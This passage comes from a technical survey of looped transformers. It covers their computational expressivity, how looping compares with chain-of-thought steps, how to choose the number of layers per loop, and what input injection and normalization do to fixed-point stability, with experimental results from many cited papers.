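For d = 40, this gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 vertices, and every two additional layers double that number. The formula is slightly conservative because it allows for rounding. By an exact count, 40 layers (17 + 2 × 11 + 1) are enough for 2,048 vertices.

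The theorem shows that little depth is necessary, but the construction also needs n³ blank tokens to hold the results for all the triples. At 1,024 vertices that is more than a billion tokens, so the method still takes a lot of computation.

If another standard conjecture holds, no transformer whose depth grows only as a power of log n can evaluate arbitrary circuits or solve certain other problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

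### What padding adds

The blank tokens are an example of padding, which gives a model more positions to compute in but no more information. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which problems padded transformers can solve when the amount of padding may be any polynomial in n.

| Number of loops | Fixed numerical precision | Precision growing with log n |
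|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | AC1 | TC1 |
| Proportional to (log n)^d | AC^d | TC^d |

Here AC^d and TC^d use the same gates as AC0 and TC0 but have depth proportional to (log n)^d. Padding gives a transformer room for parallel work, while looping adds steps that can depend on earlier results. Without more loops, a transformer stays within TC0 under any polynomial amount of padding. The results hold for both soft and hard attention. Extra width, meaning longer vectors, doesn't help once each position has enough bits to tell it apart from the others.

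The table also shows that whether parity needs only constant depth depends on precision. With fixed precision and a fixed number of loops, padded transformers are limited to AC0, which provably excludes parity. At fixed precision, logarithmically many loops are enough, because the model can combine bits in pairs. Chiang and Cholak avoid the AC0 limit by using values such as 1/n, which need more precision as n grows. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, so the fixed-precision column is arguably closer to practice, but its vectors must get longer as n grows, and its model can have different parameters for each input length.

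Copying and addition are both in AC0, so a padded transformer needs no extra loops for them even at fixed precision. So all three running examples can have shallower solutions than the programs that take about n loops. Those programs use more loops so that the step can be simple and stay the same at every length.

### Telling the block which loop it is in

In a strictly weight-tied model, the block receives no signal of how many loops have run, so it must compute the count from the hidden state if the procedure requires it. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages, much of the block computes which positions are still active. Building the round number into each layer reduces the total from 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5, or from 89 to 45 for a thousand symbols.

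Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, found a related limitation when a looped network has to reproduce a list of stored values. Their construction handles one value per loop. With identical parameters in every loop, they could guarantee only that the error would not exceed the largest difference between neighbouring values. For the list 2, 3, 9, that allows an error of up to 6. When they multiplied part of the block's output by different scaling factors in each loop, the network could reproduce any list exactly.

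Xu and Sato's result bounds the error of one construction. It does not prove that every weight-tied block must do as badly, although they describe the error as a limitation of looped models. Storing separate factors for each loop would make the parameter count grow with the loop count, so their practical version uses a small network to generate them from the loop number, a method called timestep encoding.

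Timestep encoding had mixed results in the experiments. On the longer of two versions of edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another, it raised accuracy from 47.7% to 88.3% with 100 loops. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy from 87.9% to 90.2% with 32 loops but lowered it from 65.6% to 62.0% with 16. The theory assumes a fixed input length, so it doesn't show whether timestep encoding helps with length generalization. It might not, because running extra loops on a longer problem gives the block loop numbers that did not occur in training.

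The same paper proves that, with enough loops, a single shared layer can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a fixed length, as long as reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. The construction can require an enormous number of loops. For four tokens with one number each, it takes 200,014 loops when the range of each number is divided into just ten intervals.

### Loops and written steps

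Writing out intermediate results also adds sequential steps, and has been compared directly with looping in several theorems. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compare a model that runs (log n)^k loops with one that writes the same number of steps, for some whole number k. The looped model can solve every problem in TC^k, while the model that writes its steps cannot solve any problem outside TC^(k−1).

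Loops may be more powerful than the same number of chain-of-thought steps because a short chain of thought has few possible outcomes. If each step writes one of two symbols, log₂ n steps can produce only n different texts. For n = 1,024, that is ten steps and 1,024 texts. A circuit can check all the texts in parallel at constant depth and keep the one the model would have written, so log₂ n written steps add only constant depth. They therefore remain in TC^0, while log₂ n loops can solve graph connectivity. In the general case of log^k n steps, loops are strictly more powerful only if TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, which is unproved.

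The same number of steps can still require different amounts of computation, because a loop recomputes every position. Xu and Sato leave a comparison of total arithmetic to future work.

The theorem in the other direction, that sampling lets a chain of thought approximate counts that a deterministic loop can't, is also conditional. It assumes that efficient randomized algorithms can approximate some counts that efficient deterministic algorithms can't. Many complexity theorists expect the opposite, since they believe randomness can be removed from efficient algorithms without making them much slower. The theorem also compares a model that samples with one that doesn't, so the difference comes from randomness as much as from writing out intermediate steps.

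Loops can also imitate written steps directly. According to Le and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) showed that a looped transformer can reproduce the output of m chain-of-thought steps in m loops, as long as the original model always writes its highest-scoring token. The construction needs more than loops:

- m extra token positions to hold the intermediate results
- a block with a few more layers than the original transformer
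- longer vectors at each position
- a constant number of additional attention heads

It therefore moves the written steps into the hidden state without shortening the computation, and its power doesn't come from looping alone.

In another construction by Saunshi and colleagues, a single shared layer composes n permutations in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops. For S5, the layer's feed-forward part has 14,442 units, of which 14,400 correspond to the possible pairs of permutations. The layer's vectors get longer as n grows, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal keep the model's size fixed but use eight layers per loop.

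A model can also divide the work between loops and text. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) constructed a transformer that runs L loops before writing each token, and simulates one step of a general-purpose computer in each loop. Compared with writing a token after every step, this reduces both the number of tokens and the length of text the model must keep available by a factor of L. With L = 10, a simulation of 1,000 steps takes 100 tokens, but the model still performs all 1,000 steps in sequence. The construction assumes that the model's memory already contains the input in a special arrangement, and Zhou and Lu don't count the computation needed to prepare it.

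### What the theorems leave to training

As with the hand-written programs, training may not find suitable parameters even though they exist. Zhou and Lu conjecture that more loops per token could make learning harder, because with L loops the training text would include only every L-th intermediate result and no direct guidance on the steps between.

A few theorems cover learning, but only in much simpler models. Le and colleagues describe two, both of which assume linear attention instead of ordinary attention and particular kinds of random data. In one, the parameters that best fit a line to examples make the model perform several steps of a standard optimization method as it runs. In the other, training leads the model's outputs to match those of an iterative method for finding the main direction of variation in a dataset. Neither result extends directly to the transformers that researchers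 train on parity, copying and addition.

Experiments sometimes agree with the theory. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to compose the even permutations of five objects, their best models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the sequence length doubled, close to the four more layers required by their construction without shared layers. For parity, two layers are enough in theory, but training still fails to find a solution that works at all lengths.

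## Choosing how many layers each loop has

The loop count and the program for the repeated step don't determine how many distinct layers the block should have. The block must be deep enough to complete one whole step, because any unfinished work has to wait for the next loop, which runs the same layers. But every layer runs in every loop, so adding one layer to a block that loops T times adds T layers of computation.

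Each layer gathers information by attention only once, before its feed-forward network processes each position. A step therefore needs at least two layers if the result of one lookup determines where to look next. Independent lookups can share a layer because each layer has several attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel.

### The depths used for six tasks

Fan and colleagues chose a different block for each of their six tasks. The last column below is an interpretation based on the hand-written programs for parity, copying and addition, and on the task definitions for the other three.

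| Task | Layers (k) | Heads per layer | Work in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 64 | Shift the bits, then XOR |
| Copying | 2 | 8 | Shift the symbols |
| Binary sum | 2 | 16 | Shift the bits, update a digit, pass on a carry |
| Addition | 3 | 8 | Combine two rows of digits, shift one of them |
| Unique set (list each symbol once) | 3 | 8 | Check whether a symbol is new, then place it |
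| Multiplication | 4 | 8 | Shift one number and add it to a running total |

Parity fits this reading well, since attention can do the shift and the feed-forward network can do the XOR. But the reading doesn't explain well why the copying model has one more layer than the parity model, when copying needs one fewer operation. The extra layer might help the copying model work out where "one place to the left" is, since it received no position information, but the parity model received none either.

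For addition, the looped block must line up the two numbers as well as perform the repeated step, because these models have no separate layers before the loop. In the published code, lining them up takes five attention operations, each using the result of the one before. The trained model's three layers can't do all five in one loop, so it must either spread the work over several loops or line up the digits in some other way.

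Fan and colleagues don't report varying the number of layers in the loop for a given task, so their results don't show that addition needs three layers or that copying would fail with one. The number of heads also differs between tasks. Each layer splits a vector of 256 numbers among its heads, so each of the 64 heads in the parity model gets four numbers, while each head in the addition model gets 32.

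### What each layer costs

Fan and colleagues give the cost of running a looped model on an input of length n as

O(k · T(n) · n²)

This means that for long inputs the cost grows in proportion to k · T(n) · n², ignoring constant factors. The n² arises because attention in each layer compares pairs of positions. Their addition model has k = 3 and runs n loops for n digits:

| Digits (n) | Layers in block | Layers executed | k · T(n) · n² |
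|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 24,000 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 192,000 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 256,000 |

Doubling the length multiplies the compute by eight, while adding a fourth layer to the block increases it by a third at any length. If a method needed only ⌈log₂ 40⌉ = 6 loops, it could use a 20-layer block and execute 120 layers, the same number as a three-layer block looped 40 times. A deep block is therefore practical when the number of loops grows slowly with length.

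The formula overstates how fast computation grows for short inputs. In a standard layer with vectors of 256 numbers, the arithmetic that grows with n² exceeds the rest only beyond about 1,500 tokens. For a few dozen digits, the computation in each layer is nearly proportional to n, so doubling the length of an addition roughly doubles the computation per layer and quadruples the total.

The amount of compute also depends on how the model stops. If it has to run for a maximum number of loops and then pick the most confident output, that maximum replaces T(n) in the formula.

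### Twelve layers with different amounts of sharing

One way to separate the effect of depth from that of weight sharing is to fix the effective depth and vary the number of distinct layers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* They executed 12 layers in every model, cycling in order through between 1 and 12 distinct layers. Two distinct layers, for example, make a two-layer block that loops six times, while 12 make an ordinary transformer.

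The models read a list of permutations and had to give the combined result at every position. One version used S4, the 24 permutations of four objects. The other used A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, which is as hard as S5 in complexity theory but has a smaller table of combinations to learn. Each score is the share of correct positions on lists of 64 permutations, twice the longest training length, averaged over three runs.

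| Weight groups | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, equal width | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| S4, equal parameters | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A5, equal width | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| A5, equal parameters | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With equal parameter counts, every A5 model with three or more groups stayed at chance. A model that solved the first two positions and guessed the rest would score about 0.05.

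The two comparisons disagree because each changes something besides the sharing. At equal width, the model with 12 groups has about ten times as many parameters as the model with one, so it may do better because it is larger. At equal parameters, the width has to shrink as the number of groups grows. A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so with 12 groups each layer has about 29% of the original width. It may be hard to fit A5's 3,600 pairwise combinations in a layer that narrow, whether or not the model reuses it.

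The equal-width results don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reusing weights is necessary for learning A5, since every model with more than one group scored higher than the fully shared model. They do suggest that, with a fixed parameter budget, using a few wide layers repeatedly is better than using many narrow ones once.

Three runs per setting is also few for a task this erratic. In the paper's main experiments, only 8 of 22 A5 models trained from scratch learned the task, so luck could explain many of the differences in the table. Luck is less likely to explain the failures with equal parameters. The paper's text reports nine failed runs, although the table's four settings, with three runs each, would make twelve. At a success rate of 8 in 22, all nine runs would fail less than 2% of the time.

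A second layer doesn't necessarily add a second round of communication. Zhang and colleagues disturbed parts of a trained two-layer block one at a time and found that the first layer's attention carried nearly all the information moving between positions. The second layer's attention did almost nothing, but that layer's feed-forward network still mattered.

### Trading layers for loops

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, varied both block depth and loop count on a different task. Their models read a shuffled list of the links in a 16-node ring, then had to report the node a given number of links from the start. With 32 executed layers, blocks of two, four and eight layers solved the task in at least four of five runs, but a 16-layer block looped twice and a model with 32 distinct layers never did. With 16 executed layers, blocks of two and four layers succeeded in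 two of five runs, and deeper blocks always failed. No model with eight or fewer executed layers succeeded.

All those models used the same learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each update. At a lower rate, the model with 32 distinct layers succeeded in four of five runs, and a four-layer block looped eight times succeeded in all five. The 32-layer model could therefore represent a solution but was harder to train. Sesodia and colleagues did not try the lower rate on the 16-layer block, which might also have succeeded with it.

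The eight-layer block solved the task with four loops, although the longest routes take eight steps even in the shorter direction around the ring. In the runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined, the block followed several links per loop. A block can therefore do more than one step of the obvious procedure per loop, so the one-step rule gives only a minimum depth.

Comparisons like these can mislead when models run for more loops than they did in training, because the same number of loops can be a larger multiple of one model's training count than of another's. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) trained models with four loops of six layers, two loops of twelve, or one pass of 24 (an ordinary transformer). When all three ran for 32 loops, which was 8, 16 and 32 times their training counts, they scored 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490 on a task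 called "circuit". When each ran for eight times its own training count, the scores were 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828, and six runs per model were too few to tell the models apart. On a second task, the six-layer block kept a clear lead over the ordinary transformer.

### Adding many numbers

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) asked whether a k-layer block looped L times can match a model with kL distinct layers. One task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The table gives accuracy on sums of 32 numbers. All the looped models executed 12 layers.

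| Distinct layers | Run once | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 loops) |
| 2 | 38.8% | 99.5% (6 loops) |
| 3 | 60.7% | 96.6% (4 loops) |
| 12 | 100.0% | – |

One layer was enough to learn to add 32 numbers, provided it ran 12 times. Since there were fewer loops than numbers, the model can't have been adding one number per loop. The training data included sums of 32 numbers, so this tests whether a small block can learn the task, not whether it generalizes to longer problems.

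Two other tasks gave similar results. In the first, the model looks at the last letter of a string, finds that letter's previous occurrence, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this up to 32 times. With six executed layers, looped blocks of one, two and three layers all scored at least 99.5%, and six distinct layers scored 99.6%. The second task consisted of chains of arithmetic equations. With eight executed layers, looped blocks of one, two and four layers scored 73.2%, 73.6% and 71.6%, compared with 73.2% for eight distinct layers.

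A single repeated layer can also add two long decimal numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained models on numbers of up to 40 digits, written lowest digit first. On numbers longer than those in training, one layer looped 16 times did better than 16 distinct layers, with about a tenth of the parameters. However, the looped model was also trained with a different loss, which included the output after a random smaller number of loops, so looping may not account for the whole gain.

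### Language models with 24 executed layers

Saunshi and colleagues made the same comparison with language models trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Every model in the table executes 24 layers. The scores are average accuracies in percent, and the math column also gives the difference from the ordinary model in percentage points.

| Block × loops | Math word problems | Simple reasoning tasks | Recall of facts |
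|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 (ordinary) | 29.3 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
| 12 × 2 | 34.3 (+5.0) | 51.2 | 9.3 |
| 8 × 3 | 28.4 (−0.9) | 55.3 | 8.5 |
| 6 × 4 | 29.8 (+0.5) | 56.1 | 8.2 |
| 4 × 6 | 24.8 (−4.5) | 56.9 | 6.7 |

The best block depth depended on the task. Shallower blocks did better on simple reasoning tasks where the text supplies all the facts, such as following the assignments a = 1, c = a. Recall of facts and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, both got steadily worse with fewer distinct layers. Math word problems showed no steady trend, and differences of less than a point probably mean little.

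Another experiment suggests that the four-layer block did badly on math because it had too few parameters, not because four layers were too few to repeat. Saunshi and colleagues trained models with 24 separate layers and added a loss term that encouraged each group of k layers to have weights similar to the next group's. The model with groups of four scored 36.4 on math and the one with groups of twelve scored 32.3, the reverse of the ranking for strict loops.

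Another option is to loop only the middle layers. Saunshi and colleagues built a model that runs four layers once, the next four layers four times, and the final four once. Like the 12 × 2 model, it has 12 distinct layers and executes 24 in total, but it scored higher on recall of facts (11.0 versus 9.3) and lower on math (28.3 versus 34.3).

### The order of repetition

A block with layers A and B, looped twice, normally runs as A,B,A,B. A model could instead repeat each layer in place, as A,A,B,B. Takase and Kiyono (2021) call these orders "cycle" and "sequence" in *Lessons on Parameter Sharing across Layers in Transformers*. Le and colleagues note that the two orders can transform the hidden state differently even though each layer runs the same number of times in both.

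The normal order suits an algorithm whose step needs two different layers, because each pass through A and B completes a step. Repeating in place suits tasks outside n-RASP-L that need two loops in sequence, with A running the first loop and B the second. These are deductions from the programs, since the experiments below compare the two orders only on language models.

*Loop the Loopies!*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the main evidence for repeating in place. They trained mixture-of-experts language models, in which each token uses only part of the parameters, and ran every layer twice. In their 6-billion-parameter model, in-place repetition started slightly behind whole-stack repetition on average benchmark scores but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

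Gao and colleagues suggest that this happens because a layer receives more similar inputs when its two runs are adjacent, though they did not test this directly. When a 48-layer stack runs twice as a whole, the third layer has to work at depths 3 and 51. Repeating layers in place also makes it easier to split a large model across several processors, because each processor can finish all the repetitions of its layers before passing the result on.

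Other comparisons favour the normal order:

- Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained ordinary dense models with up to 1 billion parameters. Repeating in place was sometimes competitive in small models with two loops, but looping the whole stack was generally best for a given number of parameters. When training computation was scarce, looping only the middle layers gave a better return.
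- *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) tested models with 135 and 360 million parameters and two or three loops. Whole-stack repetition beat in-place repetition, and looping the middle layers as a group was the most consistent choice.
- *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which the normal order was marginally better, but notes that in-place repetition could save time by keeping one layer's weights in fast memory while it repeats.

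These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues. Ekbote and colleagues trained on at most 155 billion tokens, and at that point in training the in-place model in *Loop the Loopies!* was also behind. The difference could also come from the mixture-of-experts design.

The two orders are the extremes of a range. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) uses an order between them, repeating groups of neighbouring layers (for example, A,B,A,B,C,D,C,D). It reports better results than other fixed ways of sharing layers, with fewer distinct parameters.

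### A procedure for choosing k

No published rule gives the right block depth for a new task. The evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. Write out one step and count the longest chain of attention operations in which each depends on the one before. Use that number as the first guess for k. If the model has no separate layers before the loop, allow for any preparation that the block must also do.
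2. Train blocks with one layer fewer, the same number, and about twice as many. Keep the width and the loop count T(n) fixed, and use several random seeds and at least two learning rates.
3. Repeat the comparison at equal effective depth, giving the shallower blocks more loops. This shows whether the extra computation is more useful as new layers or as more repetitions.
4. Among the blocks that solve the training lengths reliably, compare results on longer inputs. If two do equally well, take the one with the lower k · T(n).

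The strongest sign that k is too small is that the model fails on inputs that need only one or two steps, the failure persists across seeds and learning rates, and an extra layer fixes it. Extra loops may not help such a model, because its block hasn't learned the step it should repeat. If a model handles short inputs but fails on long ones, or gets early positions right and late ones wrong, the cause is more likely to be the loop count or the training.

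A block with enough layers can still be too narrow. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer blocks to combine just two permutations from S5. With vectors of 128 numbers, the model had not learned the task after 40,000 training steps. With vectors of 256 numbers, it learned the task in about 6,500.

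## Feeding the input back in at every loop

In the basic update, h_{t+1} = F(h_t), the block receives the input only once, as the starting state. Any information about the input that is needed later must remain in the hidden state, which the block rewrites in every loop. Input injection gives the block the original embeddings again each time.

In this line of research, the practice comes from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), which calls it recall. Their networks looped convolutions instead of attention. They reasoned that an imperfectly trained network may lose or distort some information in each loop, and that these losses could add up over thousands of loops. Supplying the problem again at every loop prevents the network from losing it. Fan and colleagues also credit deep equilibrium models, a 2019 design that searches directly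 for a hidden state that another loop would leave unchanged.

### Ways to inject the input

Write e for the input embeddings. The simplest method adds them to the state before each loop:

h_{t+1} = F(h_t + e)

Yang et al., Fan et al. and Kuo et al. all use this form, which needs no extra parameters. The first loop receives 2e if the state starts at e, as in the model of Kuo et al., and e if the state starts at zero.

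The other common method is a learned linear mix:

h_{t+1} = F(W_h h_t + W_e e)

W_h and W_e are learned matrices, so the model can learn how much of the old state to keep and how much of the input to add. Zhang and colleagues concatenate the two vectors and pass them through one linear layer, which is equivalent. Bansal and colleagues use a convolutional layer instead of a linear one. Plain addition is the special case in which both matrices are the identity. For vectors of d numbers, the two matrices together have 2d² parameters, or about 131,000 when d is 256.

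Models with separate layers before the loop can inject the output of those layers instead of the raw embeddings. For example, Le and colleagues describe how the looped language model Huginn feeds its block a fixed representation of the input in every loop.

Another design choice is where in the layer to put the mix. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) compares two placements. In what follows, g(h) is the mix W_h h + W_e e, A is attention, M is the feed-forward network, and N is an optional normalization step.

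External placement:

- z = N(g(h_t) + A(g(h_t)))
- h_{t+1} = N(z + M(z))

Internal placement:

- z = N(h_t + A(g(h_t)))
- h_{t+1} = N(z + M(g(z)))

External placement, the usual choice, replaces the old state with the mix at the start of the loop. Adding e to the state is one example. In Labovich's variant, internal placement, the old state continues unchanged, and the mix affects only what attention and the feed-forward network add to it.

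### An example with one number

Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the block halves it on every loop. Starting from 8, the state goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and on towards 0. Starting from 100, it also ends up near 0, so after enough loops you can't tell which number it started from.

If the loop also adds the starting number x_0 back each time, the update becomes x → 0.5x + x_0. Starting from 8, the state goes 8, 12, 14, 15, 15.5 and approaches 16. Starting from 3, it approaches 6. In general, it approaches 2x_0, the only solution of x = 0.5x + x_0. This value is a fixed point, meaning that another loop leaves it unchanged, and it depends on the input.

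This loop also recovers from errors. If the state should be 14 but something changes it to 10, the next values are 13, 14.5 and 15.25, which still approach 16.

A loop without injection could remember its input by multiplying by exactly 1, which makes every number a fixed point. But the slightest change to that multiplier ruins the memory. At 0.99, the state keeps 82% of its starting value after 20 loops and less than 1% after 500.

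### What Labovich proved

Labovich extends this reasoning to looped networks in general. Without injection, the fixed points are isolated and countable for almost all parameter settings. The exceptions are cases like the multiplier of exactly 1. If normalization keeps the state within a bounded region, there are only finitely many fixed points. The input can only determine which of these points the state ends up at, not where the points are.

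The second result is that if a loop without injection converges to a fixed point that attracts nearby states, the gradient to the input shrinks exponentially with the number of loops. This gradient measures how much the final state changes when the input embeddings change slightly. In the halving example, it is 0.5^T after T loops, or about one millionth after 20. Training therefore gets almost no signal about how the input should affect the final state.

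With injection, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. Writing f for one whole loop and x* for the fixed point, the gradient approaches

dx*/dx_0 = (I − ∂f/∂x*)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x_0

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. For x → 0.5x + x_0, this gives 1/(1 − 0.5) × 1 = 2, which matches the fixed point at 2x_0.

These results don't prove that a loop without injection can't solve an algorithmic task. There are only finitely many binary strings of a given length, so a countable set of fixed points could include one for every possible answer. Parity needs only two. Copying 20 bits would need about a million, and the loop would have to take each input to the right one, which the vanishing gradient suggests would be hard to learn. Each set of fixed points also applies to only one sequence length, so those that a model learns for 32 bits may not help with 512.

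The proofs also depend on an assumption about how the network responds to its parameters. Labovich considers this assumption mild and proves it for a simple linear network, but does not prove it for transformers.

### When the state settles

Injection alone doesn't guarantee the state will settle. The loop x → 1.5x + x_0 has a fixed point at −2x_0, but a state that starts anywhere else moves further away from it. Settling depends on whether the loop shrinks or enlarges small disturbances.

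A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers that can all affect one another. The Jacobian, ∂f/∂x* in the formula above, is the table of these effects. It gives the change in each number of the next state when one number in the current state changes slightly. The spectral radius of the Jacobian is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines how disturbances behave over many loops:

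- Below 1, every small disturbance eventually dies away, so the fixed point attracts nearby states.
- Above 1, disturbances grow in at least one direction. Rounding errors constantly disturb the state, so in practice the model won't stay at such a point.
- At exactly 1, the test is inconclusive, and any convergence is slow.

The condition is local. It doesn't guarantee that the starting state is close enough to reach the fixed point, or that the fixed point holds the right answer.

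Labovich uses a simplified model to show why placement matters. Let the single number w stand for W_h, and let a stand for how strongly the layer's update responds to its input. Without output normalization, one loop multiplies a disturbance by:

- External placement: (1 + a) × w
- Internal placement: 1 + a × w

With w = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the external loop multiplies disturbances by 0.6 and is stable, while the internal loop multiplies them by 1.1 and is unstable. A small w shrinks everything in the external loop. The internal loop keeps the old state at full strength, so a disturbance shrinks only if the update counteracts it. With plain addition, w is 1 and both formulas become 1 + a, so any shrinking has to come from the rest of the block.

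Output normalization can also shrink disturbances, by rescaling the state after attention or the feed-forward network adds its result. Ordinary transformers more often normalize only the input to each of these parts, because normalizing the state itself can make gradients unstable in a deep stack.

Labovich measured the effect in one-layer models that had learned sudoku. With external injection, the loop's spectral radius at the states where the model settled was 0.96, but 5.59 when the calculation left out the normalization. With internal injection, the figures were 0.89 and 3.96. The normalization therefore did the shrinking that made those states stable.

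### Evidence from small tasks

Yang and colleagues trained looped transformers to fit a line to examples, with and without injection. Without injection, the error grew quickly once the model ran for more loops than in training.

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit prefix sums, the running-parity task, and tested them on 512 bits. Networks with recall and a new training loss solved over 97% of the strings, while networks with neither solved none. Since the training loss also differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recall.

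Fan and colleagues removed only the input injection from their model. The model was generally more accurate on longer inputs with injection, most visibly on addition, binary sum and unique set. They plotted the gains from five training runs but did not report them as numbers.

The hand-written programs don't explain why those tasks gained most, because the programs for both parity and addition work on shifted copies and never use the original input once the loop starts. One possible but untested explanation for addition is that the trained model may still need the original digits in later loops because it has no separate layers for lining up the two numbers.

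Labovich ran the largest set of controlled comparisons. The models had one layer and vectors of 256 numbers, and trained with up to 30 loops. At test time they ran for 500 loops on harder problems: sudoku puzzles that need more backtracking, chess puzzles with higher ratings, and prefix sums of 512 bits instead of 32. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent on these harder problems, averaged over ten seeds, at the best learning rate for each entry. The rows without output normalization give the better result from two ways of normalizing inside the layer.

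| Output normalization | Injection | Sudoku | Chess | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| None | External | 21.3 | 36.8 | 95.6 |
| None | Internal | 14.4 | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| RMSNorm | None | 8.5 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| RMSNorm | External | 16.8 | 37.0 | 99.5 |
| RMSNorm | Internal | 34.7 | 35.5 | 98.8 |
| Gated unit | None | 1.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated unit | External | 8.5 | 41.3 | 99.9 |
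| Gated unit | Internal | 6.3 | 36.2 | 92.9 |

RMSNorm rescales each vector to a standard size. The gated unit instead learns how much of the old state to keep and how much of the update to use.

Without injection, the models scored 0% on 512-bit prefix sums in all 12 combinations of normalization and learning rate. One combination had averaged 95% on 32-bit strings, so those models could learn the task at the training length but couldn't generalize to 512 bits. Exact match gives a score of 0% even if each string has only a few wrong bits, so these scores don't distinguish models that nearly succeeded from those that failed completely. Labovich did not report results for lengths between 32 and 512 bits.

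Injection also helped on sudoku and chess, where the inputs stay the same size. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement. Ordinary 15-layer transformers, with about 12 times as many parameters as the looped models, did about as well on chess but solved almost none of the hard sudoku puzzles.

### How much normalization adds

Labovich reports that normalizing the output adds 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. These figures compare the best model with output normalization to the best model without it, and the two models differ in other ways too. On sudoku, they differ in placement. When both use external placement, RMSNorm lowers the score from 21.3% to 16.8%. On chess, the best model uses the gated unit, which raises the parameter count from 0.98 to 1.39 million. RMSNorm with external placement scores 37.0% on chess, almost the same as the 36.8% without output normalization.

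The benefit of RMSNorm is much clearer with internal placement, where it raises the score from 14.4% to 34.7% on sudoku and from 0.1% to 98.8% on prefix sums. This fits the stability formulas, since an internal loop keeps the whole old state and has no other simple way to shrink disturbances.

Learning rate matters too. Higher rates gave W_h a larger spectral radius, and no external model without output normalization solved any hard problems when that radius exceeded 1.1. In one group of external models without this normalization, accuracy on prefix sums was 95.6% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 69.7% at 0.0003 and 0% at 0.001. At 0.0003, the standard deviation across seeds was 47 points, which suggests that most runs solved nearly every problem and the rest almost none.

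Output normalization doesn't remove this sensitivity. With RMSNorm and external placement, the same three learning rates gave 80.1%, 99.5% and 19.5%.

### Evidence from language models

Results in larger models are mixed. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested injection in a 730-million-parameter language model that loops its middle layers. Injecting the output of the earlier layers raised scores by 6.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks and by 5.5 and 4.2 points on two programming benchmarks. The gains were clearest when the prompt contained facts or instructions that the model had to keep using.

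In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), the model failed to train without input injection. Plain addition worked almost as well as a learned mix, with a loss 0.004 higher, although the model using addition trained on about 2% more text for the same amount of computation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) found the opposite. After 40,000 training steps, four models with a learned mix had losses of about 1.90 to 1.91, compared with 1.78 for a model without injection. All four started their loops from a blank or random state, whereas a model without injection has to start from the input. This may account for some of the difference. The comparison also covers only training loss.

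*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) found that feeding the input back in had almost no effect. Across five models and several forms of injection, scores changed by −0.55 to +0.45 points, while the plain loop's scores varied by 0.65 points between seeds.

These experiments mainly show whether injection makes a model easier to train or removes the need to store the prompt in its hidden state. They don't test the main prediction of the fixed-point theory, which is about running a model for many more loops than in training. A model that runs only a few loops has little opportunity to lose information about its input.

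### Models that generalize without injection

Even without injection, looped transformers can solve longer problems than those they were trained on. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped transformers without injection to follow chains of facts, such as finding the spouse of the performer of a song. The models could follow longer chains than any in training by running more loops, but running too many degraded answers that had been correct.

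Their starting weights may help explain this success. Kohli and colleagues set the final matrices of attention and the feed-forward network to zero, so at the start of training each loop leaves the state unchanged. The input is therefore fully preserved at first, and training only has to avoid damaging it too much over the number of loops the task requires.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* compares a model without input injection to one with it, similar to that of Fan and colleagues. When following links through a graph of facts, the model with injection generalized to longer chains in all six settings, while the other did so in three. When composing functions, the model with injection succeeded in every setting, while the other became much less reliable when there were more functions to choose from. However, injection may not be the reason, because the models also differ in how training sets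 the loop count, in normalization, and in where they produce the answer. They also learn different internal procedures.

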